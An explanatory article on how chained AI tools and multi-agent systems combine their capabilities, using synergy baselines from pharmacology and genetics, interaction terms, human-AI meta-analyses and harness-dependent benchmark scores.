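# Combining AI tools: joint effects on capability, how to predict them, and how to monitor for them

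## What it means to chain AI tools

Chaining AI tools means connecting a language model to other software or other models, so that one part's output becomes the next part's input. A large language model is a program that has learned to predict the next word from a very large body of text. Developers may connect it to a search engine, a document store, a service that runs code, or a second model that reviews the first one's work. Engineers sometimes call the result a compound AI system. Stryker's *What are compound AI systems?* credits a 2024 blog post from the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research Lab with an early, clear description of the idea.

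Each tool in a chain usually comes with some record of how well it works alone. The chain may work better or worse than those records suggest, and occasionally it does something that nobody had seen any of the tools do.

Suppose someone asks an agent by what percentage Denmark's wind power output per resident changed between 2014 and 2024. An agent is a language model that repeatedly uses tools and reads the results. It might first query a search engine to find four numbers, the wind power output and population for each year. It would then write a short program to calculate the change, which a code interpreter would run before returning the output. A second model would then receive the draft answer and the sources, check each number against the page it came from, and either approve the draft or return a list of faults.

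Commercial products look much like this. A developer guide from OpenAI shows a single research request that gives one model web search, file search and a code interpreter. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a larger system built on Claude models. A lead agent makes a plan, starts several subagents that search at the same time, and passes their combined findings to a separate agent that matches claims to sources.

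### The parts, and what a score refers to

A *tool* is anything that a model can call, or that a developer can give it, to do a task better. Examples include a search engine, a code interpreter, and a model that checks work, since requesting a review is also a call. A *chain* is a set of tools or models in which the output of one can become the input of another.

The *scaffold* (many engineers call it a *harness*) is the software around the model that supplies tools, memory and instructions and runs the steps. It may determine how many searches the agent can run and how much of each web page reaches the model, but discussions of "what the model can do" tend to leave it out. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who tests an agent is testing "the harness and the model working together".

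A *multi-agent system* contains several model instances that act separately and may exchange messages. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, draw the boundary by asking where the decisions happen. One model that calls ten tools and then rereads its own draft is still a single agent, because all its planning and acting takes place in one sequential loop. The Danish example becomes a multi-agent system if the checker runs as an instance of its own, with its own instructions and its own decisions to make. (The checker is then a tool and an agent at once, which is harmless as long as nobody counts it twice.)

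A *configuration* is a particular choice of which tools, models and agents to switch on. A search tool, an interpreter and a checker, each on or off, give eight configurations, from the model alone to the model with all three. Kim and colleagues' formal definition of an agent system also includes the environment in which the agents act, the communication topology (who can send messages to whom) and the orchestration policy (the rules for who acts when). Two systems with identical tools can differ in all of these. A fair comparison of configurations therefore varies only the parts under study and holds everything else constant, including the prompts and the computing budget.

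*Capability* here means the success rate of a configuration on a stated set of tasks. Model outputs vary from run to run, so evaluators run several trials of each task and keep the *trajectory* of each trial, which is the full record of steps, tool calls and messages. They also have to decide what counts as success. Anthropic distinguishes what an agent writes at the end of a trial from the final state of the environment. An agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the trial succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database. Research questions are harder to grade than bookings. The Danish question has one right answer once the statistics are chosen, but experts can disagree about whether a market survey is comprehensive. Graders of such work rely on partial checks, such as whether the sources support each claim and whether the answer covers the key facts. A capability figure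 can therefore change when the configuration, the task set or the grading rule changes.

### Series, parallel and loop

According to Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026), three patterns cover the vast majority of the agent systems that companies run in production: sequential, parallel and evaluator-optimizer. This is a vendor's impression from work with dozens of teams, not a survey result, but the patterns match three ways of connecting parts that an engineer from any field would recognise. They differ in how the success of the whole depends on the success of the parts.

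In a series connection, each step needs the output of the last. If the agent finds the wrong population figure, even a flawless interpreter will return a wrong answer. If three steps each succeed 75% of the time and their failures are independent, all three succeed in about 42% of runs. Improving one step helps more when the other steps are more reliable, so an agent gains more from a good search engine if it can also calculate. Raising one step's success rate from 75% to 95% adds 11 percentage points to the success rate of the whole series when the other two steps are at 75%, and 18 points when they are at 95%.

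A parallel connection consists of several attempts at one task, and one success can be enough. With the same 75% success rate, and again assuming unrelated failures, at least one of two attempts is correct 94% of the time, and at least one of three is correct 98% of the time. Each added attempt helps less than the one before because fewer failures remain for it to fix.

That calculation overstates the benefit of parallel attempts for two reasons. First, failures are often related, since three copies of one model may all misread the same ambiguous table. An average of 75% may even mean that the agent always answers the same three quarters of the questions correctly and always fails the rest, in which case a thousand attempts would leave it at 75%. Second, a person or program has to pick out the correct attempt, and the system still fails if a wrong one is chosen. Anthropic advises developers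 to decide how to choose before they build anything, whether by majority vote, by averaging confidence scores or by deferring to the most specialised agent.

Engineers also use "parallel" for parts that merely run at the same time, which causes some confusion. Suppose a user asks for the board members of every company in a stock index, and a lead agent gives each subagent a few companies. The subagents work simultaneously, but the answer is complete only if all of them succeed. For predicting joint performance, they should therefore be treated as a series, even though they run in parallel.

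In a loop, one part writes a draft, another tests it, and the first revises it using the test results, until the draft passes or the scaffold reaches its limit on rounds. Unlike repeated independent attempts, each new attempt starts with information about the last failure. How much a loop adds therefore depends on whether the tester can detect real faults and whether the drafter can fix them once they are described. A tester that approves everything adds computation without improving the draft, and one that rejects correct drafts can make the final result worse than stopping after the first round. Anthropic recommends using ordinary deterministic software as the tester where it exists, such as a program that checks code style, and warns of wasteful loops in which the tester keeps finding minor issues long after quality has stopped improving.

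Real systems nest these patterns. The research agent runs search, calculation and review in series, but the searches may run in parallel, and the review loops back to the start. A loop can also stop an error in the series before it reaches the user, as when a checker catches a wrong population figure. Kim and colleagues note that without such a check, errors cascade along the chain, whereas voting among separate attempts can correct them.

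### The same help, or a different missing step

Two tools extend the same capability when each, added to the model on its own, can raise the success rate on the same set of tasks. The effect of adding both depends on why the model was failing at those tasks.

Suppose the model fails the Danish question because it does not know the figures. Either a web search or a file search over a folder of national statistics would supply them. Each tool alone raises the success rate, but adding the second helps little because it supplies what the model already has. Such tools are *substitutes*. Multi-agent systems can produce substitutes by accident. Anthropic found that subagents sometimes ran exactly the same searches when the lead agent gave them vague instructions.

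Now suppose the model lacks the figures and also makes mistakes in long calculations. If it has only search, it finds the correct numbers but divides them wrongly, and if it has only the interpreter, it calculates correctly with numbers it has misremembered. Either tool by itself may leave the success rate near zero, so a developer who tested them one at a time could reasonably discard both. With both tools, the model completes the task.

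Whether two tools are substitutes depends on the tasks as well as the tools. Web search and file search give the same help on questions about public statistics. But web search can't find a document that exists only in a company's internal messages, and Anthropic describes an agent that tries as "doomed from the start". A set of tasks can include both kinds of question, and an average over the set will then obscure which ones the tools are substitutes for.

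If one search engine is down, an agent can keep working with a second that covers the same pages. A chain in which every step is necessary fails if any step fails. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe this as a general trade-off between redundancy, which makes a system robust, and effects that need several parts at once, which are efficient but fragile. They add that parts that are clones of one another can supply only redundant information, so the members of an agent team must differ in some way before they can complement each other.

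### Two meanings of "emergent"

People often call a surprising ability of an AI system emergent, and the word has two meanings that are easy to confuse.

The better-known one concerns a single model as developers make it larger. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it. The standard example is three-digit addition. In one widely quoted set of results, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) answers 1% of the problems correctly, one with 13 billion answers 8%, and one with 175 billion answers 80%.

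In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that such jumps come largely from the way researchers keep score. A model writes its answer in tokens, which are short pieces of text. Let N be the number of parameters and suppose, as the usual scaling trends suggest, that the model's prediction error per token falls smoothly as N grows. The probability of getting one token right is then

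p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α), with c > 0 and α < 0,

which climbs smoothly towards 1. But a test that demands an exact answer of L tokens gives credit only if all of them are right. If the errors are independent, accuracy is roughly p(N)^L. For an answer of five tokens, a steady climb in p from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 becomes an accuracy of 3%, then 17%, then 59%. On a chart that looks like an ability switching on.

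Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 family with two arithmetic tasks. They kept the models' outputs fixed and changed only the scoring, from exact match to the number of token edits needed to correct the answer, and the sharp jumps became smooth curves. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance on exact match. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language tasks, appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit.

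Wei and colleagues had seen part of this coming. Their own paper warns that exact matching can disguise gradual improvement, though they thought it an incomplete explanation. Later work suggests they were right to hold back. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored two exam-style benchmarks with continuous measures, among them the probability that the model gave to the correct option, and still found a threshold: performance began to climb only once the model's training error had fallen below a certain level. (The threshold lies in training error, which is not quite the same thing as size.)

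The updated survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports a result that may reconcile the two camps. Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained 200 to 250 small models at each size that differed only in their random starting point. Near the critical size, the runs fell into two groups, one that learned the task and one that did not, and the share that learned it rose gradually with size. A single run can therefore jump even though the probability of a jump changes smoothly. That would also fit with Sun and Wang (2025), who found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks across thousands of public models. The scoring rule probably explains much of the original evidence, but some jumps seem to be real.

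The other meaning of "emergent", and the one that matters for chains of tools, is that combining parts can produce something new without any model getting larger. For example, an unchanged model connected to an interpreter and a checker can do things it could not do alone. An *emergent joint effect* is a capability or behaviour of the whole system that nobody can find by testing its parts one at a time. In a mild example from Anthropic, small changes to the lead agent of its research system could change the subagents' behaviour in ways its engineers did not foresee.

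This is closer to the older scientific use of "emergence." In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) explain that in the study of complex systems, the term concerns how parts relate to wholes and doesn't require an abrupt change. They also set a stricter criterion, which requires a new, simpler description that predicts the system without reference to its small parts, as fluid dynamics describes water without tracking molecules. A chain would not meet this criterion just by scoring well. Riedl and Rosas propose a different criterion, based on information about an outcome that only the parts taken together carry.

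The dispute over scoring still applies to chains. In the earlier example of the model that needs both search and an interpreter, all-or-nothing grading gives each tool alone a score of zero and the pair a score of one, which looks like a large joint effect. If correct figures and a correct calculation each earn half a point, each tool alone scores a half and the pair scores one, so the effects add. Neither grading method is wrong. The joint effect on the success rate is real, because a user who wants the answer has no use for half of it, but anyone who reports such an effect has to state how the tasks were graded.

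Anyone who builds or oversees such systems faces three questions. What do combinations of tools do that the individual tools do not, and how often do they do less than those tools do separately? Can a developer predict this before assembling the system, given that ten optional tools allow 1,024 configurations and testing each one takes many trials? How would operators notice when a running system does something that no test of its parts revealed?

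## What tools would achieve together if they did not interact

Tools show synergy when their joint score is higher than the score they would reach together if they did not interact. Nobody can measure that second score directly, so it has to be calculated with a rule. People who choose different rules can disagree about whether the same test results show any synergy.

Pharmacologists faced this problem long before software engineers did, because doctors treat cancer, AIDS and high blood pressure with combinations of drugs. According to the review *What is synergy?*, they usually start with a reference model that gives the expected response if the drugs do not interact, then look at the observed response. They have never settled on one model, and according to *Preventing Preterm Birth*, a 2025 review of drug combinations, there is still no universally accepted guideline for choosing one.

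### Three rules and one result

Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of tasks without tools, 40% with a search engine, 50% with a code interpreter, and 65% with both. The baseline score is b = 0.20, and the scores with one tool are A = 0.40 and B = 0.50.

The *additive* rule adds the gain from each tool to the baseline. Search adds 20 points and the interpreter adds 30, so the expected joint score is A + B − b = 0.70. *The many dimensions of combination therapy* (Nyhoegen, Bonhoeffer and Uecker, 2024) traces the idea to Wilhelm Frei, who wrote about adding the effects of drugs more than ten years before Siegfried Loewe's better-known papers of the 1920s.

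The rule of *independent failures* goes back to Chester Bliss, who worked on poisons. He called two poisons independent if the share of a population that survives both is the product of the shares that survive each one. For AI tools, the tasks that the model fails take the place of the survivors. The model alone fails 80 tasks out of 100. Search leaves 60 of those 80 unsolved, which is three quarters, and the interpreter leaves 50, which is five eighths. If the tools work independently, the share that remains unsolved with both is 3/4 × 5/8, or 37.5 tasks out of the 80. The expected joint score is therefore 0.625, and the general formula is

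1 − (1 − A)(1 − B)/(1 − b).

When the baseline is zero, this becomes the textbook Bliss formula, A + B − AB. Geneticists also divide by the baseline when they combine two mutations in yeast. For example, *The strength of genetic interactions scales weakly with mutational effects* measures each mutant's growth relative to the unmutated strain and multiplies the ratios.

The *best single tool* rule takes the larger of A and B, which is 0.50 here. Pharmacologists call it the highest single agent, or Gaddum's non-interaction.

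| Rule | Formula | Expected joint score | An observed 0.65 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | A + B − b | 0.70 | 5 points short |
| Independent failures (Bliss) | 1 − (1 − A)(1 − B)/(1 − b) | 0.625 | 2.5 points of synergy |
| Best single tool | max(A, B) | 0.50 | 15 points of synergy |

A vendor could advertise large synergy and a critic could complain that the tools get in each other's way, and they would have no disagreement about the data. (The critic would be stretching a word. Interference means that adding a tool lowers the score, and here adding either tool to the other raises it.)

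Reports of synergy should include the equation used to calculate the expected effect, because the name of a rule can be attached to a different rule's formula. For example, a 2026 study of two plant extracts, *A Combination of Psidium guajava and Seriphium plumosum Modulates Glucose Metabolism*, reports "Bliss" scores but calculates the expected effect as the sum of the two effects minus the control, which is the additive formula.

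Sampling error is probably a more common problem. The additive shortfall in the example combines four measured scores, each with its own error. If each configuration is tested on its own set of 100 tasks, the shortfall has a standard error of about 9 points, so a 5-point shortfall could easily be due to chance. Each configuration would need roughly 1,400 tasks for a 5-point shortfall to be two standard errors from zero, though running every configuration on the same tasks usually reduces the number needed.

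Some researchers don't use the rules. They show that neither drug alone has a statistically significant effect but the pair does, and conclude that the drugs work together. Foucquier and Guedj (2015) explain in *Analysis of drug combinations* why this fails. Each drug alone may have a p-value of 0.051 and the pair 0.049, a negligible difference that crosses the conventional threshold for significance.

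### What each rule assumes about the tasks

For AI tools, the three rules correspond to different assumptions about which tasks each tool fixes. In the example, search fixes 20 of the 80 failed tasks and the interpreter fixes 30. If the interpreter's 30 include all of search's 20, the pair solves 50 tasks in total, which is the best-single figure. If the two groups do not overlap, the pair solves 70, the additive figure. If they overlap as much as chance would produce, 7.5 tasks belong to both groups and the pair solves 62.5.

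So an observed score of 0.65 could simply mean that the tools overlap on five tasks, without any interaction between them. This reading assumes that no tool spoils a task the model could already do and that no task needs both tools. A score below 0.50 would contradict the first assumption. A score above 0.70 would contradict the second, because some tasks must then have been solved only with both tools. Between those limits, average scores can't distinguish a real interaction from ordinary overlap. To tell them apart, a developer should record the results for each task over several trials and count the tasks that at least one tool solves.

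The best-single rule suits tools that substitute for each other, such as two search engines that cover the same pages. It is also the right comparison for someone deciding whether a second tool is worth paying for. However, beating the best single tool is weak evidence of synergy. Foucquier and Guedj point out that a combination that beats the better of its two drugs is useful, but may not exceed what their separate effects would add up to. The exception is when one of the drugs has no effect by itself at any dose. Similarly, if a checker has no effect on its own but raises the score when search is present, the best-single and additive rules give the same prediction, and the gain is a real joint effect.

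The independent-failures rule suits tools that address unrelated causes of failure, where each tool has its own chance of success on any task. The additive rule suits tools that help with separate groups of tasks, as when a test set mixes questions about recent news with long calculations. It also suits quantities with no upper limit, such as hours saved. The choice between the rules hardly matters for small effects, because their expected scores differ by (A − b)(B − b)/(1 − b). This is 7.5 points in the example, but less than a tenth of a point if the tools add only 2 and 3 points.

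Pharmacologists can test a rule with a *sham combination*. They split one drug between two tubes, pretend that the tubes hold different drugs, and check whether the rule indicates an interaction. Foucquier and Guedj describe a drug with a steep response, for which a dose of 4 gives 25% of the full effect and a dose of 8 gives 91%. For two doses of 4, the additive rule predicts 50% and the Bliss rule just under 44%. Under either rule, the drug would therefore appear to have strong synergy with itself.

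Similarly, suppose an agent rarely finishes a task with four searches but usually finishes with eight. Two search tools that each allow four searches could then look synergistic, even if they were the same tool under two names. Loewe's rule avoids this problem by comparing doses instead of effects. It counts two drugs as additive if a portion of one can replace an equivalent portion of the other without changing the result. The equivalent test for agents compares the pair with a single tool given the whole budget. This takes more measurement, because Loewe's method requires a response curve for each drug rather than one score.

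Nyhoegen and colleagues went back to the original papers and concluded that Loewe's and Bliss's rules complement each other, because Loewe wrote about drugs that act on the same target and Bliss about drugs that act on different ones. They disagree with some pharmacologists, who take the sham combination as proof that Loewe was right and Bliss wrong. Their reading seems sensible for tools too. The budget comparison suits two retrieval tools, and something closer to independent failures suits a retrieval tool paired with a calculator.

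### Ceilings

The additive formula can predict a success rate above 100%. If the model scores 0.20 alone, 0.70 with search and 0.80 with the interpreter, the expected sum is 1.30, so every possible result counts as a shortfall. The Bliss formula gives 0.925 for the same scores. Under the best-single rule, the 100% ceiling limits how much synergy can be measured. A pair that includes a tool scoring 0.80 can show at most 20 points of synergy, however well the tools work together. Stronger tools may therefore appear less synergistic only because their scores have less room to rise.

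The highest reachable score, c, is often below 100% because test sets contain broken tasks that no configuration can pass. The formula for independent failures then becomes c − (c − A)(c − B)/(c − b). If a fifth of the tasks in the worked example are broken, c is 0.80 and the expected score falls from 0.625 to 0.60. The synergy in an observed score of 0.65 then doubles from 2.5 points to 5, even though the tools and their outputs are the same.

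### Choosing a rule from data

Geneticists have had the same argument about mutations, with better data to settle it. They ask how fast a cell with two mutations should grow if the mutations are unrelated. Mani, StOnge and colleagues (2008), in *Defining genetic interaction*, counted four mathematically distinct answers in recent studies. *A self-consistent probabilistic formulation for inference of interactions* shows how two of them give different results for the same yeast measurements. If each mutation alone halves the growth rate and the double mutant grows at a quarter of the normal rate, there is no interaction by the multiplicative measure but a deviation of 0.25 by the additive measure.

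The rule can be chosen empirically, because most pairs of genes picked at random should not interact. A good rule is therefore one under which most random pairs come out as non-interacting. Fuentes Valenzuela, Francois and Skotheim (2025), in *The Product neutrality function defining genetic interactions emerges from mechanistic models*, applied this test to a collection of over 20 million yeast strains with one or two mutations. They compared three predictions of the double mutant's growth, based on the product of the two single mutants' growth rates, the sum of their losses, and the growth rate of the worse mutant. Among pairs whose fitter single mutant grew at 72% of the normal rate, the median error was 0.8% in magnitude for the product, 9.8% for the sum and 16.8% for the minimum. The middle half of the pairs still spanned 8 to 10 percentage points, so even the best rule describes only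 typical pairs. Pairs of genes within one biological process deviated more often.

Developers of AI tools can borrow the method from the yeast study but not its result, because cell growth is no evidence of how a search engine and a checker should combine. A developer with results for many pairs of tools could look for the rule that fits the pairs nobody expects to interact, then investigate any pairs that depart from it.

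### Steps in series

All three rules fail when each step of a task depends on the one before. Suppose each task requires finding figures and then calculating with them, and the model has an independent 0.5 chance of getting each step right. It completes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the tasks. A perfect search tool or a perfect calculator alone raises that to 0.50, and the two together raise it to 1.

The two steps do not affect each other, since search does not improve the arithmetic and the calculator does not find better figures. Their success rates therefore multiply, and the *product rule*, AB/b, gives the actual score: 0.50 × 0.50/0.25 = 1.00. The additive rule gives only 0.75, which would suggest 25 points of synergy. The apparent synergy is larger still if the expected score is based on independent failures (0.67) or the best single tool (0.50).

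The worked example can also be read this way. The model's baseline of 0.20 could come from a search step that succeeds 50% of the time and a calculation step that succeeds 40% of the time. A perfect search tool would then raise the score to 0.40 and a perfect interpreter would raise it to 0.50, as in the example, and the two together should reach 1.00. An observed 0.65 would be 35 points short, which would give a developer good reason to look for a fault. The same three scores are therefore compatible with expected joint scores from 0.50 to 1.00, and a developer can narrow that range only by knowing how each tool contributes to the task.

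Economists know the product rule from Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*. The title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. In Kremer's model a product requires n tasks. A worker's skill q is the expected share of the product's value that remains after that worker has done the task, and mistakes are independent. Expected output is

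E(y) = k^α · (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) · nB,

where k is capital, α measures how strongly output responds to capital, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital when every task goes perfectly. Small differences in skill become large differences in output. Ten steps at 95% give a product of 60%, and ten steps at 99% give 90%.

As in any series, a better worker adds more when the others are good. Firms with good workers will therefore pay the most for another good worker, and in equilibrium workers of similar skill end up at the same firms. The model also assumes that quantity cannot replace quality, so two mediocre chefs do not make up for one good one. That assumption is sometimes too strict for agents, because a scaffold can run a weak step several times and keep the best result, if something can recognise which result is best.

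Kremer also considers production in stages, where workers notice a defective item and stop working on it. The most skilled workers should then be at the end, because a mistake there destroys more finished work. The same reasoning supports putting the strongest model last in a chain only if the chain detects failed steps.

The product rule also explains why a bottleneck can make a good tool look useless. If three steps succeed 90%, 90% and 30% of the time, the chain succeeds 24% of the time. Perfecting one of the strong steps adds less than 3 percentage points, while perfecting the weak step adds 57. After the weak step is perfected, the same improvement to a strong step adds 9 points instead of 3. In both cases, improving the strong step multiplies the chain's success rate by 1.11. For this reason, some researchers measure chains on a logarithmic scale, where products become sums and the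 interaction disappears.

Under a strict bottleneck, output depends only on the slowest step, so improving any other step adds nothing. This often happens when requests queue for one overloaded service, which limits how many the system can process. The minimum rule that Fuentes Valenzuela and colleagues tested makes the same assumption about cells, but yeast did not behave that way.

### Interaction terms and shares of credit

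With two tools, the *interaction term* is the observed joint score, J, minus the additive expectation, or J − A − B + b. It is −0.05 in the worked example and +0.25 in the series example. Statisticians test the same quantity in a factorial analysis of variance. It is zero only when the gains add, so a Bliss-type pair always has a negative interaction term and a series pair always has a positive one. Explaining why the scores combine as they do requires information beyond the interaction term.

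A third tool brings more combinations. Suppose the developer adds a checker and measures all eight configurations:

| Tools switched on | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| Search | 0.40 |
| Interpreter | 0.50 |
| Checker | 0.25 |
| Search and interpreter | 0.65 |
| Search and checker | 0.50 |
| Interpreter and checker | 0.60 |
| All | 0.85 |

The three separate gains are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.05. The interaction terms are −0.05 for search with the interpreter, and +0.05 for the checker with either of them. Adding all of these to the baseline gives 0.80. The full system scores 0.85, so 0.05 remains that neither the single tools nor the pairs explain. This remainder is the *three-way interaction*, which game theorists call the Harsanyi dividend of the group. In general, with v for the score of a configuration,

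v(ABC) − v(AB) − v(AC) − v(BC) + v(A) + v(B) + v(C) − v(none).

The signs alternate so that the smaller effects cancel out, and the same pattern holds for four or more tools. A developer who tested every tool and every pair would still miss the three-tool interaction term. This term is also much harder to estimate than a single score because it accumulates the errors of eight measurements.

The *Shapley value* instead divides the total gain among the tools. Each tool is credited with the gain from adding it, averaged over every possible order of adding the tools. The checker adds 0.05 when it comes first (two of the six orders), 0.10 when it comes second, whether after search or after the interpreter (one order each), and 0.20 when it comes last (two orders), for an average of 0.117. Search gets 0.217 and the interpreter 0.317. Before rounding, the three values sum to the total gain of 0.65.

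The Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the tools that take part in it. This is fair, but it hides the interactions. The checker's Shapley value of 0.117 doesn't show that the tool adds almost nothing by itself and 20 points in the full system. A developer deciding whether to remove the checker needs the 20-point figure rather than the average.

Scores are *submodular*, meaning they show diminishing returns, if every tool adds at least as much to a smaller configuration as to a larger one that contains it. In the table, search and the interpreter satisfy this condition, since search adds 0.20 to the bare model and 0.15 once the interpreter is present. The checker violates it. For two tools, the rules already determine whether returns diminish. With independent failures, the gain from the second tool shrinks because it is multiplied by (1 − A)/(1 − b), while in a series chain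 it grows because it is multiplied by A/b.

Submodularity makes it safe to use a search procedure that takes little compute. A developer can start with the bare model, add whichever tool helps most, and repeat. With diminishing returns, a tool that adds nothing now will never add anything later, so the developer can discard it. Without diminishing returns, the procedure may discard the checker in the first round even though it would help later. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) applies all of these measures to a language-model agent with five optional components.

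### The baseline in practice: people working with AI

The largest body of evidence on how the choice of baseline changes the conclusion concerns people who use AI advice. Researchers distinguish *augmentation*, where a person with AI does better than the person alone, from synergy, where the pair does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. This definition of synergy uses the best-single rule. The other rules would be awkward here because they need a score for the case with neither the person nor the AI, and in that case there is no decision to score.

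Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, collected 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, a difference between two averages in units of standard deviations. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. Both figures come from the same experiments, so the sign changes only because the baseline does.

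Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers an almost entirely new set of studies, which used generative AI. In its October 26, 2026 release, pairs of a person and an AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61; 1,955 effect sizes) and 0.35 lower than the better of the person and the AI alone (0.18 to 0.52; 171 effect sizes). If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.53 puts the average pair ahead of about 70% of people working alone.

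The agreement between the two analyses is fairly persuasive, but the newer one deserves more caution. Only 171 of its effect sizes come from experiments that tested the AI alone, and those experiments may differ from the rest, so the gap between +0.53 and −0.35 is a less clean comparison than the 2024 gap. AI agents also searched for the studies, judged them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. Both analyses also have a small statistical bias, because choosing the higher of two noisy averages tends to overstate the baseline.

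Still, the best-single rule is the least demanding of the three when both parties can contribute, and the average pair fails even that. Results vary widely around this average. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss in the 2024 paper, people classified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. With the same interface and an equally accurate AI, people who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone, the AI 73%, and the pair 69%. A company that compared the second pair only with its own staff would see a 14-point improvement, although the AI alone scored 4 points higher than the pair.

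The two cases fit the general pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues reported in 2024. When people were better than the AI, pairs outperformed people alone by an average effect size of 0.46. When the AI was better, pairs did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the advice. In nearly all of the experiments the person made the final decision, so when the AI was better, the choice between the two answers was left to someone who was probably poor at making it.

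Dividing the work between the person and the AI may help. In the 2026 update, pairs that did this showed more synergy than others. The 2024 analysis found no significant difference, but only three of its experiments assigned subtasks in advance. The researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory, since experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways.

### Shared errors and double counting

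A pair can fall short because its members know the same things, or because whoever combines their answers does it badly.

Shared knowledge sets an upper limit. Two systems that each succeed 75% of the time can solve 94% of the tasks between them if their failures are independent, but only 75% if they always fail together. For the cases in between, let ρ be the correlation between their failures. The chance that both fail is

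0.25² + ρ × 0.25 × 0.75.

With ρ = 0.5, even a judge that always picks the right answer when there is one would succeed only 84% of the time.

Combining two opinions badly can be worse than ignoring one of them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses a person who treats an AI's advice as independent evidence although both have drawn on some of the same sources. Psychologists and economists call this *correlation neglect*. Suppose a doctor considers a disease as likely as not. A laboratory test then favours the disease by 4 to 1, and the doctor's own examination speaks against it by 6 to 1. The combined odds are 4 to 6, a probability of 40%, so the doctor correctly leans against the diagnosis. Now an AI system that has seen only the same laboratory test reports that the disease is likely. If the doctor counts this as a second piece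 of evidence at 4 to 1, the odds become 16 to 6, or 73%. The doctor now wrongly leans towards the diagnosis, although the AI has added no information.

In Amin and colleagues' model, the benefit of advice is the value of the AI's information beyond what the person already knows, minus a penalty for using it badly. The value of this new information can be smaller than the AI's value on its own, or larger, which happens exactly when the joint value of the person's and the AI's information exceeds the sum of their separate values. This is the additive test applied to information instead of test scores. Amin and colleagues give the example of a rare disease for which the doctor's observations and the AI's analysis come from different sources, and may together justify treatment when neither is enough alone.

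The size of the penalty depends on the overlap, the share of the AI's information that is redundant given what the person knows. With little overlap, even a person who neglects correlation gains from the advice. With moderate overlap, advice from a weak AI does harm, but advice from a stronger one helps. With high overlap, the best arrangement is always either the person alone or the AI alone. At any level of overlap, if the AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better, the AI alone eventually does best. These results come from a model, and real people make other mistakes too, including ignoring good advice. But the results match the finding that pairs lose most when the AI is the stronger partner.

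Some evidence suggests that the loss is avoidable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reports that statistical formulas combining independent human and AI judgments reliably beat both, which suggests that the useful information is often there but people fail to extract it. Its re-analysis of the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Without that feedback, human–AI pairs tended to do worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.17), and with it they tended to do slightly better (g = +0.12), though neither figure is clearly different from zero.

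The contrast was sharper where the AI explained its advice. Explanations were associated with a loss of 0.31 without feedback and a gain of 0.30 with it, although the gain is based on 24 effect sizes and its interval includes zero. None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the contrast. If the effect is real, participants did better when they had a chance to find out when the AI was wrong.

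## Assembled systems that outperform their parts

Developers who present a new AI system usually publish two scores, one for the model alone and one for the full system. In the earlier example with search, an interpreter and a checker, these would be 0.20 and 0.85, the first and last rows of the table. Comparing them shows that the joint capability exists, which may be all a buyer or a safety team needs to know. To divide the 65-point gain among the three tools, or to find out whether the system needs all of them, someone would also have to measure the six configurations in between.

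The two runs often differ in other ways too. The full system may have more time, a larger computing budget or a second model to call, so some of the gain may not come from the tools.

### One model in two scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. Scores depend on how many actions the model needs compared with human players. In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one scaffold and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. (ARC Prize runs the benchmark.)

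In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the private reasoning from earlier moves and, when the conversation grows too long, replaces older material with a summary, a step called *compaction*. The adapter changes what information about a game the model can keep, but it adds no search engine, calculator or other outside help.

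The two headline scores also come from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. The 62.7% is from the "max" setting and the 99.9% from "high". The full results allow a fairer comparison:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
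| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

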